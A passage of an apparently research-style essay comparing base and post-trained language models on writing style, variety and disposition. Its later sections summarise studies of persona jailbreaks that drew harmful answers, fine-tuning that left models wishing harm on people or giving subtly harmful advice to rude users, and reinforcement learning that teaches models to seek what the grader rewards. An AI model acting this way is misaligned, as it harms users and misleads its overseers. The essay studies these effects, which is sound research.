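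Researchers should measure stance separately within each register. If the model's encyclopedia entries contain more hedges and more uses of "I" as the forum share rises, even though the entries in the training data stay the same, then forum text is changing the voice of another register. If only the number of forum replies changes, then the mixture affects how often each voice appears but not the voices themselves. Counts of Hyland's markers would test this directly, and Biber-style scores like those that Milička and colleagues apply to generated text would detect broader changes in grammar. Researchers should then repeat the whole procedure after identical post-training, given that the 4chan result reversed.

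No published experiment seems to combine these elements. Niklaus's group fixed the source text but measured ability, and Li's group measured tone but let the topics vary. In a closely related study, *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) ask what novels contribute to a model compared with newspapers, Reddit and Wikipedia. They conclude that models draw on familiar features of fiction, but they studied BERT, which fills in missing words and so has no comparable default output.

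A university laboratory could probably do the training. Each of Li's models, with about a billion parameters, took under 12 hours to train on 16 graphics processors, or less than 192 processor-hours. Five mixtures with three runs each would take under 2,900 processor-hours, less than half of what Minder's group used to pretrain a single 3-billion-parameter model. Writing the passages would be an extra expense.

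## Comparing the writing of base and tuned models

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made base models more toxic but tuned models less toxic, which suggests that a tuned model can be a poor guide to how its base model writes. Researchers therefore test both versions to find out what post-training does to a model's writing. Most of these comparisons in English find that base models write more like people than tuned models do and produce more varied samples. One study of four pairs of base and tuned models found no significant difference, but much of the disagreement probably comes from its prompts and the text it used as a standard.

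### Setting up the comparison

The cleanest comparison uses a base model and a post-trained version of it, so the two share a pretraining corpus and a size. Both models continue the same opening of a human text, and the researcher compares the results with what the human author wrote next. If the opening comes from a romance, the researcher compares the continuations with the rest of that romance rather than with an average of all English prose.

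The two halves of a human text can also score differently on Biber's dimensions, so the comparison needs a baseline for how much a human text varies internally.

Milička and colleagues built their benchmark along these lines. They took 500 recent British texts in many genres, gave each model the first 500 words, and kept the rest, about 1,500 words, as the reference. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, explain that 500 words come to about 670 tokens, which left room for a continuation even in the oldest model, whose limit was 2,049 tokens. They then scored everything on Biber's six dimensions. For each dimension d, a model's score is

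b_d = mean(h₂ − m) / SE(h₂ − h₁)

h₁ and h₂ are the scores of the first and second parts of a human text, and m is the score of the model's continuation. The numerator is the average gap between the human and model scores. The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two human parts, which puts dimensions that vary a lot within texts on the same scale as steadier ones. The overall score is the length of the resulting vector, √(Σ b_d²), so a lower score means a more human-like style.

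The score b_d counts standard errors, so it measures how clearly a gap stands out from chance, not the size of the stylistic difference. Suppose the difference between the two human parts has a standard deviation of 9 points on Dimension 1. With 500 texts, the standard error is 9/√500, or about 0.4, so a model that averages 2 points below the reference scores about 5. With 2,000 texts, the standard error halves and the same model scores about 10, although its writing hasn't changed. An effect size would divide by the standard deviation and give 0.22 both times. The distinction doesn't matter for ranking models on the same 500 texts, but a score of 40 doesn't mean that a reader would notice an enormous difference.

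### Results for British texts

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. It differed from them about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. Another base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, especially on Dimension 3, where most other models moved strongly towards explicit reference. Its continuations shifted significantly on three other dimensions, but by similar amounts across genres.

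Milička and colleagues value davinci-002 because its training data ends in June 2021, before chatbot text spread across the web. They suggest that this helps explain its good results. An early cutoff can't be essential, though, because the Llama model did better with data that runs to December 2023.

Most of the other models moved in the same directions, towards informational, explicit and less abstract writing. They had little trouble with Dimension 2, which measures storytelling. In one memoir passage, the author describes using the word "hope" almost as an apology. The Llama base model continues in the same plain, hesitant first person, while GPT-4.5, a tuned model, piles up adjectives, calling hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

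The tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B failed completely on some texts. Its continuations of those texts clustered around −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4. Academic prose averages about −15 on Dimension 1 in Biber's material, so these continuations may be breakdowns rather than examples of another human register. An average over all 500 texts would combine these failures with many much better continuations.

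The researchers had no true base model for GPT-3.5, so they compared the chat version with a version that completes text without a chat format but was also instruction-tuned. On the first two dimensions, the differences were mostly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, while news and academic texts changed little. A test on news alone would have missed most of the effect. The comparison probably understates the effect of post-training, since both versions have had some.

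Temperature made no systematic difference. The one odd exception was GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which did very well at temperature 1 but had the second-worst overall score at temperature 0.

Milička and colleagues say their English results agree with those of Reinhart and colleagues (2025), who studied grammatical and rhetorical features in model writing. The agreement matters because Reinhart and colleagues looked at individual constructions rather than Biber's combined dimensions.

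### The effect of the instructions

The base models received only the opening of each text. The tuned models also received an instruction to continue in the same manner and style for at least five thousand words, with no need to be factually correct. Without this instruction, they tended to summarise the text, evaluate it or answer questions in it. Post-training causes that habit, but the instruction makes the comparison uneven.

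Asking for five thousand words could affect style by itself. The human references were less than a third as long, and human texts in this corpus became more informational as they went on. A model generating five thousand words might move further in that direction, or run out of material and repeat itself. The length target could also have contributed to the failures of the tuned Llama model.

In another test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, followed by a request to continue the text. Its style shifted a great deal, and fairly evenly across genres, and the output resembled that of GPT-4 models more than that of GPT-3.5 with the short instruction. The prompt changed the style without changing the model's parameters, so a similar difference in style between a base and a tuned model need not come entirely from post-training.

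A fairer test would give both versions the same plain text, once with the instruction and once without it. If the gap remained without the instruction, the instruction could not be the cause. Tuned models might still summarise the text instead of continuing it, and the researcher would have to count those cases separately.

### Czech

So far, the advantage of base models has been shown only in English. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable Czech; they tended to repeat fragments or switch to English. That left only GPT-3.5 in completion mode to represent base models, although it is a tuned model, and its overall score was close to the chat version's. Milička and colleagues conclude that no truly functional base model exists for Czech.

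Tuned models also did worse in Czech. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40 overall, which only the worst models exceeded in English. Part of this gap comes from the formula, because the Czech test used 676 texts and eight dimensions, compared with 500 and six for English. If a model shifted by the same number of standard deviations on every dimension in both languages, its Czech score would be higher by a factor of √(676/500) × √(8/6), or about 1.34. A Czech score of 40 is therefore comparable to about 30 in English, which is still far from the best English results.

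### Continuing human conversations

Kang and colleagues compared matched pairs on dialogue. The models read a conversation and wrote the next turn for one of the people in it, eight times per conversation. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chats between people and AI systems, and two sets of dialogues in which people book services or plan trips. The researchers tested seven pairs and published full results for six.

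One of their tests measures each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on the real human replies and on its own. A model that had learned exactly how people reply should predict both about equally well, because its own replies would come from the same distribution as the human ones.

Their other main measure, MAUVE, compares the two collections of replies as wholes. Software converts each reply to an embedding and sorts the embeddings into groups, about 100 of them for the Reddit data. This gives two histograms, P for people and Q for the model. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, it forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and calculates two numbers:

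exp(−c KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c KL(P‖R))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and c is a constant. The first number falls when the model writes kinds of reply that people seldom write, and the second falls when it misses kinds that people do write. MAUVE is the area under the curve of one number plotted against the other for all values of λ. A value near 1 means the two collections are practically indistinguishable.

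The table gives the results for Reddit. The last column estimates how many of the eight replies were distinct in meaning.

| Model | Version | Perplexity, human replies | Perplexity, own replies | MAUVE | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 23.2 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
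| Mistral Small 24B | Tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 14.7 | 17.9 | 0.96 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tuned | 36.8 | 2.9 | 0.41 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 14.5 | 23.3 | 0.96 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Tuned | 129.9 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Tuned | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

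The tuned models' perplexity was much lower on their own replies than on human ones, by a factor of 34 for Qwen3 8B. The base models' perplexity was 22 to 61 per cent higher on their own replies, although Kang and colleagues describe these models as close to parity. This gap is still small next to that of most of the tuned models. Its direction fits Cao and colleagues' finding that a base model's output becomes less predictable after it samples a rare token.

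Across all five collections, the base model had the higher MAUVE score in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were the Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues about booking restaurants and other services, where the tuned versions scored higher (0.75 to 0.71 and 0.72 to 0.71). Base models scored no more than 0.71 on MultiWOZ, compared with about 0.96 on Reddit. The tuned Qwen2.5 models also matched people's mix of conversational moves on MultiWOZ, such as requesting, informing and thanking, more closely than their base versions did. The prompt lists the customer's goals, which limits how much sensible replies can vary, so following the list closely may matter more than sounding like a particular person.

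A high MAUVE score is only indirect evidence about register. MAUVE relies on clusters of embeddings, and when Wettig and colleagues clustered documents by their embeddings, the clusters matched topics much better than formats. A tuned model could therefore score lower because it raises different subjects from people rather than because of its grammar. As in the British test, only the tuned models received an instruction, in this case to continue the conversation as the user.

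The difference in manner is clearer in the trip-planning dialogues, where each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences. When the other speaker asked, "Hi, how are you doing today?", the person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-safe places with outdoor seating. On average, tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The gap is somewhat inflated because tuned models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier for the labelling model to find.

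### Loss of variety

The last column of the Reddit table uses the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different replies in a set. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λs here are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between every pair of replies, scaled to sum to 1. Eight identical replies score 1, eight unrelated ones score 8, and two groups of four identical replies score 2 if the groups are unrelated.

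Base models scored between 6.2 and 6.5 for variety, and tuned models between 3.3 and 5.1. The real gap may be larger, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before scoring. Five copies of one reply and three unrelated replies would then score 4 instead of 2.9. The base models' variety could also be too high, but the data has only one human reply per conversation, so how eight different people would score is unknown.

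Some of the variety survives if the tuned model selects replies instead of writing them. Kang and colleagues had base models write several candidate replies and a tuned model choose one without changing it. On Reddit, this kept MAUVE at 0.92 to 0.93 and the number of distinct replies at about 5.5. Selection by the tuned model therefore narrowed the output somewhat, but much less than having it write the replies.

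Tuned models are also less varied in tasks that require variety. When asked for random numbers, they favour 7, and in some rock-paper-scissors situations they become almost fully predictable. Base models do better at both tasks. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reports that alignment also reduces the diversity of models' concepts.

Li, Shi and colleagues found that tuned models get worse at predicting arbitrary documents and reuse the same stretches of text across samples. They suggest that these stretches act as an implicit plan that keeps a long answer coherent. Tuning would then reduce variety but help models stay on track, which base models tend to fail at.

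Some of the apparent loss of variety may also be harmless. Tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and their answers are longer, so one answer can contain what several base samples would have given separately. A traveller who gets five suggested destinations in one reply has lost little compared with one who has to ask five times. This applies to requests for information but not to fiction or random numbers, where a longer answer doesn't make up for less variety between answers.

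More variety doesn't always make text more human-like. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* stories from the headline and the first three words. They analysed the results with a formal grammar of English and measured diversity with the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each construction or word type. Human journalists had the most varied sentence constructions, but the base models had more varied word types than the journalists. The newer tuned models had less varied word types than the base models.

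The base models' extra variety came partly from words such as "I", "you" and "we". One of them wrote of "a time when we could blame our problems on Bush", which sounds more like an opinion column than a news report. These models may have scored well on variety because they sometimes strayed from the style of a news report.

Sentence length gives a similar picture, with the two kinds of model on opposite sides of the journalists:

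| Measure | Base models from 2023 | Journalists | Newer tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in tokens | 18–19 | 22 | 26–30 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 35–39% | 32–33% | 1–4% |
| Sentence fragments | 10–13% | 12–13% | 2% |

The tuned models wrote almost no short sentences. They also used more participle clauses, such as "killing all on board", than the journalists or the older base models did. Nieth and colleagues found the same tendency in seven tuned models but couldn't tell whether it came from pretraining or post-training. The result from Gude and colleagues is only weak evidence that it came from post-training, because they compared older base models with newer tuned ones instead of matched pairs. They also asked the tuned models for a paragraph of two or three sentences, which may have encouraged long sentences.

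### A study that found no difference

Mahapatra argues that post-training isn't the source of the "AI voice". The study counted 24 features in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. The features include semicolons, bullet points, headers, hedges and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra divided its frequency in each model's outputs by its average frequency in a sample of 100,000 documents from a pretraining corpus. In every model, including the five base models, this ratio was below 0.9 or above 1.1 for between 15 and 23 of the features.

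The study includes four pairs of base and tuned models:

| Pair | Features off, base | Features off, tuned | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 18 | 22 | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 22 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 22 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 18 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the changes in the mean ratio is statistically significant, but three of the four were increases, and the number of features that were off rose in all four pairs. The lack of significance is weak evidence that there is no difference, especially with averages this unstable. In the tuned OLMo model, headers were about 2,100 times as common as in the corpus, and this feature alone accounts for about 87 of the 104.6 points. The Mistral pair also isn't properly matched, because it combines version 0.3 of the base model with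 version 0.2 of the tuned one.

The count of features is also stricter than it looks. In the Pile sample, "delve into" makes up 0.00006 per cent of tokens. The 1,000 outputs had at most 1,024 tokens each, so at the Pile's rate the phrase would appear about 0.6 times in total. A count of zero gives a ratio of 0, and a count of one gives a ratio of at least 1.6. No count gives a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, so any text of this length would fail on this feature, including text drawn from the Pile itself.

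Even so, one of the study's results challenges the post-training explanation. The Llama 3.1 8B base model used "delve into" at a higher rate than any other model in the study, nearly 180 times the rate in the corpus. A few samples stuck in a loop could have inflated this figure, and the model's pretraining data may include chatbot text. But before post-training, this model already had a habit that many readers associate with chat assistants.

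### Why the studies disagree

Model size doesn't explain much of the difference between Mahapatra's results and those of the British test, although Mahapatra's base models have between 410 million and 8 billion parameters and the best model in the British test has 405 billion. Kang and colleagues tested one of Mahapatra's models, the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and found that its Reddit replies were much closer to people's than the tuned version's were. Mahapatra also found no significant correlation between size and divergence.

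The prompts matter more. A 500-word excerpt from a memoir gives a base model plenty of evidence about the author and the situation. Mahapatra's prompts are single-line requests, such as one for a detailed analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. In the mixture formula, such a request leaves the author uncertain but makes some kinds of text, such as student essays and answers to instructions, much more likely. Length may matter less than the kind of text in the prompt. Some of the chats that Kang and colleagues used contain only a greeting and a reply before the turn to predict, and base models did well overall on the collections that include them.

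The prompts matter even more because Mahapatra compared the outputs with a pretraining sample that mixes forum posts, code, news and other text, while every prompt asks for an expository essay. Human essays about remote work would probably also contain far more phrases such as "in conclusion" than the average web page. Mahapatra partly attributes the divergence to this shift in context, but the study includes no human essays, so there is no way to tell how much of a base model's divergence comes from the essay register and how much from the model. The lack of a human baseline could also hide an effect of post-training, because essays may differ from average web text much more than the two versions of a model differ from each other.

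The results also depend on which features are measured. Biber's dimensions measure grammar and leave out headers and bullet points, which dominate Mahapatra's averages. Formatting and grammar can change in different directions. Freeburg had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics and counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. The base model used 28 of these in 8,186 words, and the tuned model used 5 in 9,241. For this model, post-training seems to have reduced formatting, which fits the slight fall in Mahapatra's mean ratio for the same pair.

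Freeburg also counted em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing. The base model used four, or 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the tuned model used none. If both models used them at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about 5 per cent of the time, or more often if em dashes came in clusters. The tuned model's zero is more reliable than the base model's 0.49, because two tuned Llama models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words in another of Freeburg's tests. Other developers' tuned models used many, up to 10.6 per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1, while eight published human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg compared base and tuned versions only for Llama 3.1 8B, so these figures can't show whether post-training raised the rate in the other models.

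Researchers could separate the effects of prompts and features without generating new text, because the continuations from the British test are free to download. They could count Mahapatra's 24 features in the output of both versions of Llama 3.1 405B and compare the counts with those for the human continuations. If the base model came closer to the human text on those features too, the one-line prompts and the corpus average would probably explain why Mahapatra found no difference. If it didn't, post-training may change grammar more consistently than it changes punctuation, formatting and stock phrases.

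## Testing whether tuning changes more than register

A tuned model could differ from its base model in grammar, headings and em dash use and still give the same advice and refuse the same requests. Comparing the two models within one register can separate these differences in manner from differences in disposition, but researchers disagree about what results to expect.

### Three accounts of post-training

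In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in a paper on a model called LIMA. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was that a pretrained model followed instructions well after training on 1,000 examples. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training than this.

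Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task T, given a pretrained model θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to reach a target score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra parameters. For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to score 72.2 per cent on school maths problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. The checkpoints came from before midtraining, so the instruction data in that stage can't account for the result. Before post-training, the best scores required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, but afterwards short programs were enough.

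A short program can still change a model deeply. The instruction "Always recommend the more expensive option." takes up less than 350 bits, and a model that followed it would have a new disposition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction-following, so their results concern abilities and don't show what happens to choices. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews findings that post-training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply and the tokens that mark style. These findings also leave open what happens to choices, because the first few tokens often settle the choice. A reply that opens with an apology, for example, usually goes on to refuse.

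The Persona Selection Model gives post-training a larger role. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines one character from the many that the model learned to simulate, and that this character's traits largely explain how a chat assistant behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is. On the "operating system" view, the model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. On the opposite view, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas. If training rewarded user engagement, a router could keep picking whichever persona held the user's attention, even if none of the personas had that aim.

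A third possibility is that post-training creates dispositions that no character in the training text had. Marks and colleagues accept that this can happen in principle. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely, has taught networks to play chess and Go starting from random parameters, with no characters to draw on. Among recent researchers, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closest to this position in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They argue that reinforcement learning teaches models to work out what the grader will reward, since this helps in almost any task.

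The three accounts make different predictions, if we extend superficial alignment from abilities to choices:

| Account | Base model shown examples of an assistant's replies | Tuned model writing in another register | Inside the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial alignment | Chooses as the tuned model does | Chooses as the base model does in that register | Almost nothing new |
| Persona selection | Comes close, if the examples identify the right character | Keeps the Assistant's choices as long as the Assistant is speaking | The Assistant resembles characters the base model already represents |
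| New dispositions | Never makes some of the tuned model's choices | Keeps some choices whoever is speaking | New features that affect choices |

### One request, two answers

Suppose someone writes that a landlord will take £50 a month off the rent in return for a year's rent in advance, and asks whether to accept. A base model might continue with a forum reply such as this invented one:

> Honestly I'd take it, £600 is £600. Did the same at my last place and it was fine. Just make sure you get a receipt.

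A tuned model might answer:

> A saving of £600 is worthwhile, but I would not pay a full year in advance. If the landlord goes bankrupt, you may not recover the money. You could offer three months' rent instead. I would get any agreement in writing.

"Honestly", the missing subject in "Did the same" and the tuned model's full sentences are differences of wording. The recommendation is a difference of choice, and so is the decision to mention bankruptcy. On paperwork, the two replies make much the same choice in different words. One way to check this sorting is to rewrite a reply in the other register and see what survives:

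> Nah, don't hand over a whole year. If he goes bust you'll never see it again. Offer him three months and get it in writing.

This now sounds like a forum, but it still gives the tuned model's advice.

A single pair of replies could differ by chance, so a researcher would sample each model many times in each register and count how often it gives each recommendation. The table shows the share of replies that advise accepting the offer, using invented numbers.

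| | Forum reply | Assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 35% |
| Tuned model | 30% | 20% |

When each model writes in its usual register, their scores differ by 50 points (70 against 20). Putting the base model in the Assistant's register reduces the gap by 35 points, which leaves 15 to attribute to post-training. If both models write forum replies instead, the gap is 40 points, which leaves only 10 to attribute to register. Both calculations are correct, because register affects the base model more than the tuned one. The gap therefore can't be divided in a single way between register and disposition. A study needs to test both models in both registers, but most cover only two or three of the four combinations.

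In this example, the tuned model gives similar advice in both registers, as persona selection predicts. Under superficial alignment, the two rows would be the same.

### Giving a base model the Assistant's register

Developers used base models as assistants before post-training became routine. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested a similar method called URIAL, which combines a few examples with an explanation of the task. Prompts like these gave modest gains with the shortest programs, but training on examples did better when the program could be longer.

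There is less evidence about choices. In the refusal study, the label "assistant" raised base models' refusal rates only part of the way to those of their chat versions, though a description of a polite assistant raised them much more. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the prompt already described the base model as an AI assistant, and post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate of bad actions only modestly. Some of that drop may come from the prompt used after post-training, which also asked for good behaviour.

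Sample conversations demonstrate choices about what to say as well as a register. If one of the fourteen conversations contains a cautious answer about money, the base model may advise caution about the rent because of that example. The examples should therefore cover unrelated matters, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and the researcher should repeat the test with several sets by different writers. If the advice about the rent changes a lot from one set to the next, the Assistant's register alone doesn't determine it.

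A base model trained on older text would make a cleaner test than Olmo 3 Base, whose midtraining data includes assistant replies. If Olmo 3 Base behaved like its tuned version, the cause might be those replies rather than any human character.

### Taking a tuned model out of it

Marks and colleagues describe informal tests in which Claude models continued text outside the Assistant's turn. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a programming notebook and completed the file. A base model might easily have done the same.

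A coin-flip test gave a different result. The prompt was a user message that offered one of two tasks depending on how a coin landed, and it broke off just before the outcome. Heads meant a probability question about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model gave each side about 50 per cent.

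Nobody in the text controls the coin, so an accurate prediction would be close to 50 per cent whoever was speaking. Superficial alignment doesn't obviously explain this result, because a preference between tasks isn't a format. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they also say that the model itself may have acquired the preferences, or that it may now predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The message had the usual label for a user's turn, which makes the Assistant relevant, so the same coin flip in a novel or a news report would be a stricter test.

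Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when it had to continue a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax. Here the choice to avoid the subject persisted in a register far from chat, though Marks and colleagues report no result for the base model.

Choices are much less stable when the prompt changes the speaker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three tuned models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests, such as a violent eco-extremist. The models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without a character. This is roughly what persona selection predicts, since the character's values replace the Assistant's. But the comparison with the anthrax list is loose, because the three models were open ones from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and Claude may simply have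 had stronger safety training. A more informative test would have one model answer the same questions twice, once as the Assistant in a slangy register and once as the extremist in a formal one.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also looked for the Assistant in the activations of these models, which are the numbers a network computes at each token. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt. An automatic judge marked how fully the model had taken on the role, and answers that didn't do so were dropped. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get vectors for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

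v = mean(ordinary answers) − mean(roles the model fully played)

A similar direction can be found without using the ordinary answers. The role vectors vary most along a line from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant lies very near the consultants' end. The roles fall in much the same order along this line in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before post-training. They took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions as they completed openings about a speaker's job or character. The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly or kind. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant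 gets most of its character from helpful people in the training text and that the association with AI comes later.

This is good evidence that the base models already had the ingredients. It doesn't rule out that tuning added new ones, since a direction that separates helpful answers from theatrical ones would probably bring out helpful people in any model that could represent them. The base version of Gemma also arranged the roles in nearly the same way as the tuned version, but it was processing the tuned model's answers, not its own.

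Conversations can move a tuned model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tuned models stayed near the Assistant's end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but poorly predicted the change in position since its previous reply (0.10). "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading name, because a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before.

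Position on the axis is related to choices too. The further a role took a model from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far away, though, and only the demon is especially harmful. Lu and colleagues then stopped the activations from moving too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

h is the activation, ⟨h,v⟩ is its position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 4 and the position is 1, the formula adds 3v and brings the position back to 4. Any position above 4 stays as it is. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

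The axis still doesn't separate register from disposition, because the roles differ in both. A bard writes in verse and has different priorities from a consultant. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models far from the Assistant, the models took on invented identities, and two of the models wrote mystical, poetic prose. To isolate disposition, a researcher could compute a second axis from answers that give the same advice in different registers, remove it from v, and test whether what remains of v still reduces harmful answers.

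Other studies of model internals mostly find continuity between base and tuned versions. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested whether three pairs of models could detect emotion in short scenes without emotion words, such as a table set for two beside a photograph and an urn. Using either version's activations, a simple classifier separated these scenes perfectly from neutral ones. Keeman treats this as a test of the Persona Selection Model, which implies that models learn to represent emotion in pretraining. But because all the scores were perfect, the test could not show whether one version detects emotion better than the other, and two versions that both detect grief may still respond to it differently.

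Marks and colleagues also review studies that break activations down into features, each corresponding roughly to a concept. In one study, under 1 per cent of the features were specific to the tuned model. Such features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or chat-template markers. However, a few features can have large effects, as the refusal direction did in two base models.

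### Training in one register and testing in another

If training changes only register, its effects should stay in the kind of text the model trained on. Marks and colleagues describe a well-known result that contradicts this prediction. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests later expressed, in ordinary conversation, a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, and since the code was essentially the same, its wording can't explain the difference. Marks and colleagues argue that training favours the sort of character who would have written the reply. Someone who deliberately writes insecure code is probably malicious unless they are just following instructions.

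*Story Imprinting* (2026) moves further from chat by training on third-person stories about people. In one experiment, it trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a helper gives someone advice. In 100 of them, the person insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. When all the training stories were harmless, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

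Another experiment separates manner from preference. The researchers trained copies of Kimi-K2.6 on three sets of 4,000 stories, then asked the Assistant to choose between tasks. The helpers in the stories give good advice about both spreadsheets and emotional troubles, and never say which they enjoy. Only the narration hints at their preference, for example by describing fingers that stop mid-keystroke.

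| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Narration with no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The preference carried over from narrative prose to direct answers in a chat, and partly to tasks that weren't in the stories. In the related experiments, the Assistant rarely narrated and still identified itself as an AI. Because the preference carried over mostly without the storytelling, it would be hard to call this a change of register.

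Some characters influence the Assistant more than others. In another set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the preference reversed. The researchers also swapped the two animals between the characters, so the result doesn't depend on bees being easier to learn. In a test using the same method, the Assistant was more likely to copy people with a mug or sweatshirt from an elite university than people with one from a less prestigious university, at 49.6 against 21.7 per cent.

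*Story Imprinting* presents these results as a complication for the Persona Selection Model. A story about someone else gives no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and probably no character in the pretraining text changes the subject to bees when told not to edit a draft. A defender could reply that the training taught the model something new about helpful people in general, which it then applied to the Assistant. On this account, p(u|c,z) in the mixture formula changes for every helpful speaker z, while the choice of speaker stays the same. This explains why resemblance matters so much, but it gives up part of the original idea, because the Assistant's habit is then new and only the character it attaches to comes from pretraining.

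These results call for caution, partly because most of the training used the chat template. A user asked for each story and the Assistant wrote it, so the stories were still the Assistant's own output. The effect of resemblance largely held when a base model was trained on the stories without a template, but mixing in ordinary pretraining text made it much weaker. Training on stories can also shift choices for reasons unrelated to the characters. In a test with pairs of fictional charities, GPT-4.1 chose the one that helps future generations 16 per cent of the time. After training on stories that argued for both sides, with universities assigned at random, it did so 69 per cent of the time.

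### Does reinforcement learning create new dispositions?

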